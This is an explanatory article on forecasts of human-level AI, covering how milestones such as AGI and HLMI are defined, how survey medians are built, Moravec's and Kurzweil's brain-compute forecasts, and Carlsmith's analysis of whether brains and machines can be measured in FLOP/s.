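# Forecasts of Human-Level AI and the Dispute over Comparing Brains with Machine Learning Systems

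## What is being forecast, and what is being compared?

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will be able to do nearly every intellectual task that a human can. Many start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The roboticist Hans Moravec made such an estimate in the 1980s and asked when computers would match it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later made similar forecasts, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a far more elaborate model that also begins with a brain estimate. Critics reply that brains and machine learning systems (programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules) have too little in common to be measured on one scale. Others accept the scale but doubt that it helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

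The two sides often argue about different questions, partly because forecasters predict different events and partly because "comparing brains with machines" can mean at least two things.

### The milestones

The most common name for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses it for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The researchers say the first such system will be well above the median on some tasks, because current models already outdo people at many things while lacking generality. Human performance also improves with better tools and textbooks, so the report uses the people of today as its standard.

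Researchers given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about whether it already exists. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% answered that it already exists, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech. The poll is small and provides little evidence about the field as a whole.

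High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the surveys of AI researchers that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to leave out tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what firms will adopt. Taken literally, this is a much higher bar than DeepMind's AGI, because it covers every task, including manual work, and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. A system that reasons as well as the median person but cannot wire a house could count as AGI but not as HLMI.

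Other surveyors have used the same abbreviation, HLMI, for something easier, so a forecast date for HLMI means little without the definition behind it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined it as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, defined it as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

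Cotra's report forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on the AI's effect and leaves open what kind of system it is. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the report for general readers, narrows the definition to systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems might arrive before machines can do everything a human can. They might also arrive after machines match the median person, since the median person does not do research.

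The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades. AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to its latest survey, announced as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, answered in December 2024. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That gap of 56 years is smaller than the 69 years in the 2023 survey, which had HLMI at 2047 and full automation at 2116.

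In theory the two events should nearly coincide, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. Some of it may come from the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who dated full automation had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may well have made them more cautious. The gap is therefore good evidence that describing the event differently shifts the answer by decades, but weaker evidence that researchers believe automating all jobs will take half a century longer than automating all tasks.

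### Neurons, parameters and FLOP

Forecasts that start from the brain use some terms from neuroscience. A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and a human brain contains somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes the basic mechanism. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly on branches called dendrites, and these signals raise or lower the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to the synapses, where the neuron meets others. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the voltage of the next neuron. The synaptic weight is the expected size and direction of that shift, and it changes with the past activity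 of both neurons.

Most of the estimates that Carlsmith collects imply that a brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses (1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). He also lists signals that this simple account leaves out, such as chemicals that diffuse widely between cells. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these signals matter.

The designers of artificial neural networks kept the basic outline of a neuron but dropped nearly all the biology. An artificial unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. If the inputs are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2, the products are 1, −1 and 0.6, and the sum is 0.6. In a common type of unit, a positive sum goes on to the next units unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The weights, together with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters.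 Because of the shared outline, people often compare units to neurons and parameters to synapses. The analogy is loose, since a parameter is a single stored number and a synapse is living tissue.

Training sets a network's parameters through what Karnofsky describes as a massive amount of trial and error. To train a network to tell dogs from cats, engineers start with random parameters and feed in perhaps a million labelled photographs. After each guess, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make a correct answer more likely next time. When engineers later run the trained network on a new photograph, it produces an answer, usually without any change to its parameters.

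Both activities require computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The unit in the example above needed three multiplications and two additions to compute its sum, so it used five FLOP. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, related to FLOP as speed is to distance. A machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, or 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6e19 FLOP. A machine half as fast reaches the same total in two days. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and others use "FLOPs" for the plural of the total.

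Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At full efficiency, the machine just described would label one picture in a hundred-thousandth of a second and complete the training in a little under three hours. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played almost five million games against itself in training.

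Running a human-level AI and creating one require different amounts of computation. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, but this estimate covers only running the system. Moravec and Kurzweil tried to predict when hardware would be powerful enough to run a mind's worth of computation. Cotra tries to predict when somebody could afford the training, which requires estimating the total FLOP needed and making many further assumptions about how much practice a network needs.

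### Capacity and capability

People may compare the capacity or the capability of brains and machine learning systems. Capacity means what each has or uses, such as operations per second, synapses or parameters, the amount of data it learns from, and the energy it consumes. Capability means what each can do, which people test by giving both the same exam or job.

A system's size and its abilities can give very different impressions of how far AI has come. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a bit smaller than a mouse brain by the estimates in Cotra's report. Yet Karnofsky thought its writing was close to that of a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word. GPT-3 also lacked abilities that mice have, such as finding their way to food.

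A forecast can use either comparison. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra start with capacity. Surveys about HLMI ask directly when machines will do the tasks, and some forecasters address the same question by extrapolating from the length of the tasks that AI systems complete.

An objection to one kind of comparison may not apply to another. A neuroscientist might argue that a synapse does so much more than a parameter that comparing their numbers is pointless. Even if she is right, that doesn't undermine a trial that times a programmer and a model fixing the same bug. Likewise, a critic may distrust a model's test scores because its training data may have contained the answers, but that is no reason to reject an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

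This independence is limited for forecasts based on capacity, though. The milestones all describe what machines can do or what effect they have, not a number of operations, so anyone who forecasts from capacity must also assume that enough computation will turn into ability. In Cotra's model, as Karnofsky describes it, the assumption is roughly that if someone could pay for brute-force training on the key tasks, transformative AI would probably follow. Karnofsky notes that this could fail because it may prove prohibitively difficult to set up training that gives a system a huge number of tries at something like original research. Carlsmith likewise writes that his own estimate, even if right, does not imply systems as capable as the brain any time soon. Critics can therefore cast serious doubt on the forecast date by disputing this assumption, even if they accept the brain estimate.

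### Reading a forecast

Most careful forecasters spread probability over many years instead of naming a single one, then quote a few points from the resulting curve. They usually quote the median, the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance. In the 2023 survey, the median for HLMI was 2047 and the 10% date was 2027. Half the probability lies after 2047, some of it long after, so the median is not a prediction that HLMI will arrive in that year. A government deciding how early to prepare might reasonably care more about the 10% date.

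The curve also shows how much probability is left over after the last date forecast. Karnofsky reports that Cotra's 2020 model gives probabilities of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% or so covers arrival after 2100 and the possibility that it never happens. This is one reason to quote medians rather than averages. If "never" has any probability, there is no average date, but the median is still defined as long as the chance of arrival ever happening exceeds 50%.

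A survey median is also constructed by analysts. AI Impacts takes three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fits a gamma distribution (a smooth curve) to them, averages the curves of all respondents and finds the year when the average crosses 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. Choosing the form of the question also involves judgement. In 2023, the median for HLMI was 17 years away for the half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away for the half who were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

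Many forecasts are conditional, meaning they apply only if some assumption holds. The HLMI dates assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. A respondent might give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on that assumption, but also see a 20% chance of a war or other disaster that would delay it past that year. Her overall probability of HLMI by 2047 would then be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so her median date would be later than 2047.

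A different condition can make the median date earlier. Cotra puts the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 80%. If we assume that it does arrive by then, the conditional median is the year in which her original cumulative probability reaches 40%, half of 80%. That year is earlier than her unconditional median of 2055, although the underlying forecast has not changed.

Phrases such as "within two decades" need the same care, because they usually leave out the probability and depend on a starting date that readers tend to forget. Counted from December 2026, the phrase means by about 2046. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for HLMI falls within that period, while the median for full automation of labor falls about half a century after it.

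## How did early forecasters get from brain hardware to a date?

The first forecasts of this kind used an estimate of how many operations per second a human brain performs and the trend in the price of computing. That price had fallen so steadily for decades that a forecaster could plot it as a line and extend it. The forecast date was the year when a machine at some chosen price would match the brain's estimated speed.

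Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s, while he was trying to get a robot to see. His adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Working on vision convinced Moravec otherwise. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), he estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations per second to a whole image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it about 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a gap of roughly that size in ten years.

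### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's later estimates start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand its function unusually well, and robot-vision programs do something similar. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) sets out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals whether one small patch of the image contains an edge or a movement. The retina seems to send about ten full sets of these signals per second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal. Multiplying 1,000,000 by 100 by 10 gives a billion (1e9) instructions per second.

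This approach avoids arguments about what happens inside a neuron. When a reader objected that tiny structures within each cell might also compute, Moravec replied that he was matching the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included whatever those structures contribute. But the approach makes the large assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit of tissue as the retina does.

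Writers cite Moravec for two different brain totals because he scaled up from the retina in two different ways. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion calculations per second (1e13, or 10 teraops). *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) cites the book for that total and for the retina's 1e9. His 1998 paper gives 100 trillion (1e14). In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explains that he scaled by the number of neurons in 1988 and switched to volume in 1998 because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

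Both of Moravec's multipliers are uncertain. He puts the retina at about 100 million neurons and, in 1998, the brain at 100 billion. That ratio of 1,000 would make the total only 1e12, so his explanation doesn't fully account for the 1988 figure. He also says the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume, but the dimensions he gives for the retina (less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick) show only that the ratio is above 30,000.

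The economist Robin Hanson (1998) and several other readers debated the estimate with Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. One of them, Anders Sandberg, doubted that the flat, highly specialised retina could stand in for the dense three-dimensional wiring of the cortex. He instead counted signals, assuming about 100 million columns of cortical neurons, each linked to 1% of the others and sending 100 spikes per second. This gave 1e16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting switching events measures the brain's activity rather than the result it computes.

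Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of about 3 trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction. If his brain estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

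### From a brain figure to a year

Moravec's price trend made these uncertainties look manageable. By his account, the computation available at a given cost grew a thousandfold every 20 years for most of the twentieth century, or doubled about every two years. He wrote in 1988 that a thousandfold error in his ratio of neurons to computations would move the arrival of fully intelligent machines by only 20 years. By the same reasoning, a tenfold error in the brain figure would move the date by less than seven years.

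The assumed growth rate matters at least as much. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec sketched a model in which a researcher's workstation needed to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. He assumed one doubling per year, so the wait was about 20 years. His own price history also included doublings every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, closing the same gap would take 30 or 40 years.

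The price of the machine also has to be fixed in advance, and Moravec changed it several times:

| Written | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | about 1e12 | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about ten years ahead |
| 1988 | 1e13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 1e13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
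| 1998 | 1e14 | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s |

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls forecasting $10,000 personal computers in 1988, and he repeated that price in 2004. But the sentence that later readers quote from the 1988 book gives the price as $1,000.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

The two 1988 dates became the subject of a dispute more than thirty years later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, imagines a series of conversations with forecasters. His fictional Moravec projects "strong AI" for about 2010, and Yudkowsky treats that missed date as the first in a series of failed forecasts based on biology.

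Several readers objected in the comments. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed to the sentence behind the table's 1988 rows, where Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 machine. Christiano read Moravec as expecting the big effects of AI sometime between those years, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines better than people in every important way within 50. The pseudonymous essayist gwern added that Moravec treated the hardware as a prerequisite and did not commit to how long researchers would need after that.

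Christiano and Kokotajlo have the stronger case about the 1988 book. Moravec wrote in 2004 that by the mid-1980s it had come to seem unlikely that anyone would devote even a supercomputer to AI, so he worked out when a cheap machine would be powerful enough. He had explained in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available. Gwern's point is less decisive because he was describing the 1998 paper. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument after another ten years.

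Yudkowsky's mistake was easy to make, because Moravec was much less consistent about when AI would arrive than about when the hardware would. The publisher's description of the 1988 book gives a date for human equivalence of within forty years, or by 2028. The preface to his next book, ten years later, again said forty years, which by then meant 2038. That same year, in a reply to another reader of his 1998 paper, he described himself as working patiently "towards AI around 2020". He then said in *Rise of the Robots* that machines running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. These last three dates span thirty years, although he wrote them within about two years of one another and used the same brain estimate throughout.

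### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil made the method famous with a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2e16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. Kurzweil still expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, no later than Moravec's date for his lower figure.

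He could do this because he thought the growth rate would itself keep rising. Kurzweil claims in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at today's rate takes only 25 years. The 25-year figure is correct if the first decade runs at twice today's rate, the second at four times and the third at eight. The first decade then produces 20 years' worth of progress, the second produces 40, and the next five years produce the remaining 40. If the rate instead rises smoothly from today's level, the same progress takes about 30 years.

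In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that a working imitation of the brain would need 1e16 calculations per second. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, by 2029. He set 2045 as the date of the Singularity, his name for the point when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates.

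Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, reached a similar date by extrapolating computing power. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI was unchanged. It was a skewed probability distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) used a similar approach in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but treated the software as a separate problem to solve after the hardware.

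### The missing software

Moravec answered mostly with history to a familiar objection, essentially McCarthy's position, that a computer as fast as the brain would still need a suitable program. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while the machines running AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second because laboratories bought cheaper computers for more people instead of faster ones. When the power available to each program began doubling yearly around 1990, robots that had struggled to cross a room started driving across country. In 1978 he had written that "with enough power anything will fly," comparing AI researchers to the inventors who tried to build aircraft with weak engines.

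Hanson pointed out that this history was incomplete. Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed more computing power. These researchers had instead chosen problems that they believed depended on how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers gave no particular reason to expect progress on those problems. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch similarly recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but had produced little.

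Moravec replied that most human knowledge is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computation and stored information. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got enormous computers overnight, but he still called computing power the "pacing factor". For the search itself, he relied on engineers copying from evolution, which he estimated had produced intelligence after at most about 1e18 survival experiments. He expected robots to go through the same stages as animals, with a commercial market paying for each step. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come directly from the brain, as better scanning let researchers work out how each region operates and build models of it.

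Both answers make the software look achievable, but neither gives a date for it. In Moravec's model, if funders dismissed all but ten of 1,000 researchers and spent the savings on supercomputers, the remaining ten would have enough computing power in year 14 instead of year 20. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. The date therefore depends on how much trial and error the problem requires, and he had no estimate of that.

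In his 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would learn from big collections of examples, and that the results would be copied into every robot sold. That is a fair description of how companies now build AI models. On his assumptions, this training barely affects the date, because when brain-level computing costs $1,000, a machine 1,000 times faster costs about $1 million, which a company can afford. But he never said how long the factory machine would have to run, so he gave no estimate of the total computation needed for training, which is the central quantity in Cotra's model. Running the machine for a year at 1e17 instructions per second would take about 3e24 instructions, and he gave no reason to think that this would be enough, or that it would not be far too much.

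### When the hardware arrived

The supercomputer came on time, with several machines passing 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s. Moravec singled out one that Virginia Tech had assembled from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky says Moravec "just about nailed this part", though Yudkowsky puts the date at 2008, a few years too late. The cheap machine came early by the 1988 standard, because graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed 1e13 FLOP/s in 2017.

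The supercomputer did not lead to human-level AI, and Moravec had not expected it to, because laboratories reserved such machines for physics and weapons work. In 2004, his company was building vehicles with computers that performed about a billion operations per second, which he considered equal to the brainpower of a guppy. His forecast for cheap machines is harder to judge because its dates, 2028 and 2030, have not passed. Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029 has not passed either.

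Moravec's predicted route to human-level AI has already proved wrong. He expected robots to acquire a lizard's sense of space first, then a mouse's adaptability, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning, with a decade for each. But GPT-3 could write passable English in 2020, even though it lacked a mouse's ability to find food. In 1991 he had also listed neural networks among the fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then stall on real problems.

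## Can a brain and a computer be measured in the same units?

Forecasts based on the brain describe it in a computer's units, usually operations or FLOP per second. Engineers know how many FLOP a chip performs each second because they designed it to add and multiply floating-point numbers. Nobody designed the brain to do this, so a FLOP/s figure for the brain is meaningless without some interpretation.

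Carlsmith explains the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you can study is an old steel one. You could work out how many bricks it takes to do the job of each piece of steel, add them up and conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. But if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, you can't answer until they say what they want to know.

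### Four meanings of equivalence

Carlsmith began his investigation expecting to find a standard meaning for "the brain's FLOP/s", but came to doubt that one exists. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups and finds a problem with each.

The simplest meaning of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s is the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could do everything a brain does. But the brain is only one way of doing these things, and it may be an inefficient one. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it with a single FLOP. The minimum might therefore be far below any estimate based on counting spikes.

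Someone could rule out such shortcuts by requiring the program to work the way the brain does, but then they have to say how closely. A program might divide the work between two hemispheres as the brain does, yet use methods no brain uses within each one. At the other extreme, it might simulate every molecule. Carlsmith found no principled place to stop between the two. Asking for "the brain's algorithm" doesn't help, because even a simple chip running a video game has several. An engineer can describe the chip as transistors, as logic gates or as circuits that add numbers, and the computation needed to copy it depends on the description.

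We can test such a definition on a machine whose speed we already know. The V100, a graphics chip, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, but simulating it transistor by transistor would take far more. A definition that requires a faithful copy of the lowest level therefore overstates the V100's speed, and there's little reason to trust it for the brain.

A forecaster might instead ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems with human abilities will use. Carlsmith prefers this to the other meanings that depend on how people could find or build such a system, because it bears most directly on when such systems will arrive. But answering it requires knowing which kinds of training produce which abilities, and from what data, which is much of what the forecaster hoped to learn from the brain.

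The remaining approach treats the brain as a computer and counts its operations, but it is unclear what to count. An operation could be a spike arriving at a synapse or an ion channel (a tiny gate in a cell's membrane) opening or closing, which happens far more often. A more sophisticated version defines the brain's computing power as the FLOP/s needed for the most demanding task a perfectly skilled programmer could program it to do. This definition gives the right answer for the V100, but it is unclear what counts as programming a brain. Teaching a person by talking to her surely counts, while adjusting the chemistry of every cell until the brain has become a different device surely doesn't. Carlsmith thinks someone might be able to draw the line precisely, but he did not try.

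### Enough, rather than equivalent

Carlsmith avoids the problem of equivalence by estimating only how much computing power would be enough to do the tasks a brain does. He says 1e15 FLOP/s would probably be enough, much as someone might say that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build a bridge. His estimate doesn't assume that the brain performs anything resembling a FLOP or that the machine resembles a brain. He defines tasks purely by their inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, so whether the machine is conscious is a separate question.

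The claim is easier to defend because it is weaker, and it would still be true if a thousandth of the budget were enough. It also assumes that the machine has all the memory and internal communication it needs, which real machines often lack. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simplified simulation of a mouse brain needs about 1e14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent graphics chip, can calculate that fast, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven chips to have enough memory. We therefore could not tell from a FLOP/s figure alone, even a correct one, which computers could do a brain's work.

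### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

To show that a given amount of computation is enough to match the brain, researchers must decide which of the brain's processes matter. Neuroscientists don't know what task most circuits perform, except near the senses and the muscles, so they have trouble saying which details a model can leave out. Carlsmith noticed that the experts he consulted handled this uncertainty differently. Some started from simple models that had worked reasonably well and wanted evidence that more detail was necessary, while others assumed the cell's full complexity mattered unless a simplification could be justified. As a result, two neuroscientists could agree about every experiment and still give very different estimates of the computation required.

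More data might not settle the matter. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The chip, used in the Apple I, has about 3,500 transistors. Another team had photographed it and traced every connection, producing a complete wiring map and a simulation that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

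Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors help with simple functions such as addition, but a careless researcher might wrongly conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none directly controlled it. Some methods found real features of the chip, such as its clock signals, but none produced anything like the account of instructions, registers and adders that electrical engineering students learn.

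"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" warns against generalising from processors to brains, and it covers the chip only while it was starting the games. Still, the chip should have been an easier case than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, behaves deterministically and allowed the researchers to record everything.

The study is less discouraging than it seems for anyone estimating the brain's computing needs. The simulation ran the games perfectly even though the methods of neuroscience could not explain how, and the computing power the games required could have been measured without knowing what a register is. Carlsmith's preferred method similarly adds up the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms without explaining what each circuit is for. Its weakness is that neuroscientists have no reliable way to measure how a neuron in a living brain responds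 to its inputs, whereas engineers know exactly how a transistor does.

### The worm and the fly

A very small nervous system is the obvious place to test the method. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, Carlsmith found no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulation project OpenWorm, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

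Researchers have made progress since then. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine the worm's neurons, body and surroundings now reproduce some basic behaviours. For the fruit fly, researchers have used the wiring map of the adult brain to build whole-brain models that correctly predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But none of the simulations the report rates does well on all ten criteria. Researchers also still can't record more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. In the worm, they have recorded about half at most.

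Researchers mainly lack measurements. A single graphics chip can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system, but wiring maps usually omit the molecular details that determine how strongly one cell affects another, and researchers rarely have both a map and recordings from the same animal. The absence of a convincing digital worm is therefore poor evidence that nervous systems need enormous computing power. But researchers can't yet run the best test of the brain estimates, which would be to simplify a working simulation step by step and see how few FLOP/s keep the worm behaving normally. Kording, who co-wrote the chip study, now wants to apply new tools to entire brains, and he too would begin with the worm *C. elegans* (Boyden and Kording, 2025, *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*).

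Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether such a model is right. In 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In its more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

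Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a model of a worm's brain to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm's wiring fixed, placed it between trainable networks that linked it to the body, and trained those networks by trial and error until the fly walked. The walking looked fine from the outside, but worms have no legs, so the model did not work the way a fly does.

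*The digital sphinx* suggests that a randomly wired network would probably have worked as well as the worm's brain, but peer reviewers pointed out that this was untested. One reviewer added that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have made real use of a rhythm in the worm's circuits. The warning about judging a model by its behaviour holds in either case.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also matches the internal causes of those outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. That would be a serious failure in a copy of a person, but it matters much less for human-level AI, because the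 milestones in these forecasts don't require a machine to reproduce a particular person.

### Does the brain compute at all?

Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. If this is false, no number of FLOP/s is enough. He does not defend the assumption, but he mentions several people who have rejected it.

In 1961, the philosopher John Lucas published an argument based on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. For any consistent system of formal rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind can't be a machine that follows those rules. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and suggested that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

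The usual reply is that the mathematician can be sure the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent. If the rules describe her own mind, she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and people can't be sure of that.

None of the milestones requires a machine to recognise the one arithmetical statement its own rules cannot prove, so a machine that cannot do this could still write software or run a laboratory.

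The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver responds to a situation because she has met thousands like it, and she could not write down everything she knows as instructions. This was a strong argument against the AI programs of the time, because programmers wrote their rules by hand. It is much weaker against machine learning, where the system learns its behaviour from examples.

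Some of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "computer". Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argue in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022) that the two sides define the word differently. In computer science, it means any physical machinery that could in theory compute whatever is computable, and the brain literally fits that definition. Outside the field, people usually mean a manufactured device that processes its inputs in sequence, and the brain is not much like that. The choice of definition matters little for estimates like Carlsmith's. They depend on FLOP being able to reproduce what the brain does, which could be true even if "computer" were a bad description of the brain.

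### Does thought need a body?

Dreyfus also thought that human intelligence depends on having a body, and some neuroscientists make a related point about animals. Brunton and colleagues write that animal intelligence emerges from interactions between the nervous system and the body, not purely from computation in the brain. In June 2026, researchers published a map of a fly's entire nervous system, including its links with the rest of the body. The map shows many local circuits coordinating behaviour together, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything from the centre, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

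Carlsmith accepts that many tasks need more than a brain, and for those tasks he estimates only the computation needed to replace the brain's part. If circuits elsewhere in the body also contribute to a task, a machine needs more computation or a suitable body. This is a reason to correct the estimate rather than abandon it.

The objection is stronger as a claim about learning. Perhaps nobody can acquire a human understanding of the world without moving around in it and handling things. If so, a machine might have enough computing power and still lack the right experience. Language models are evidence against the most sweeping version of this claim, since they do a good deal of intellectual work after training mostly on text. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the emulation report, calls them brain simulators "in a sense", because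 they replicate some human behaviour without the brain's architecture. Language models are much weaker evidence about manual work, which HLMI includes and some definitions of AGI leave out.

### Can a machine learn human behaviour from data?

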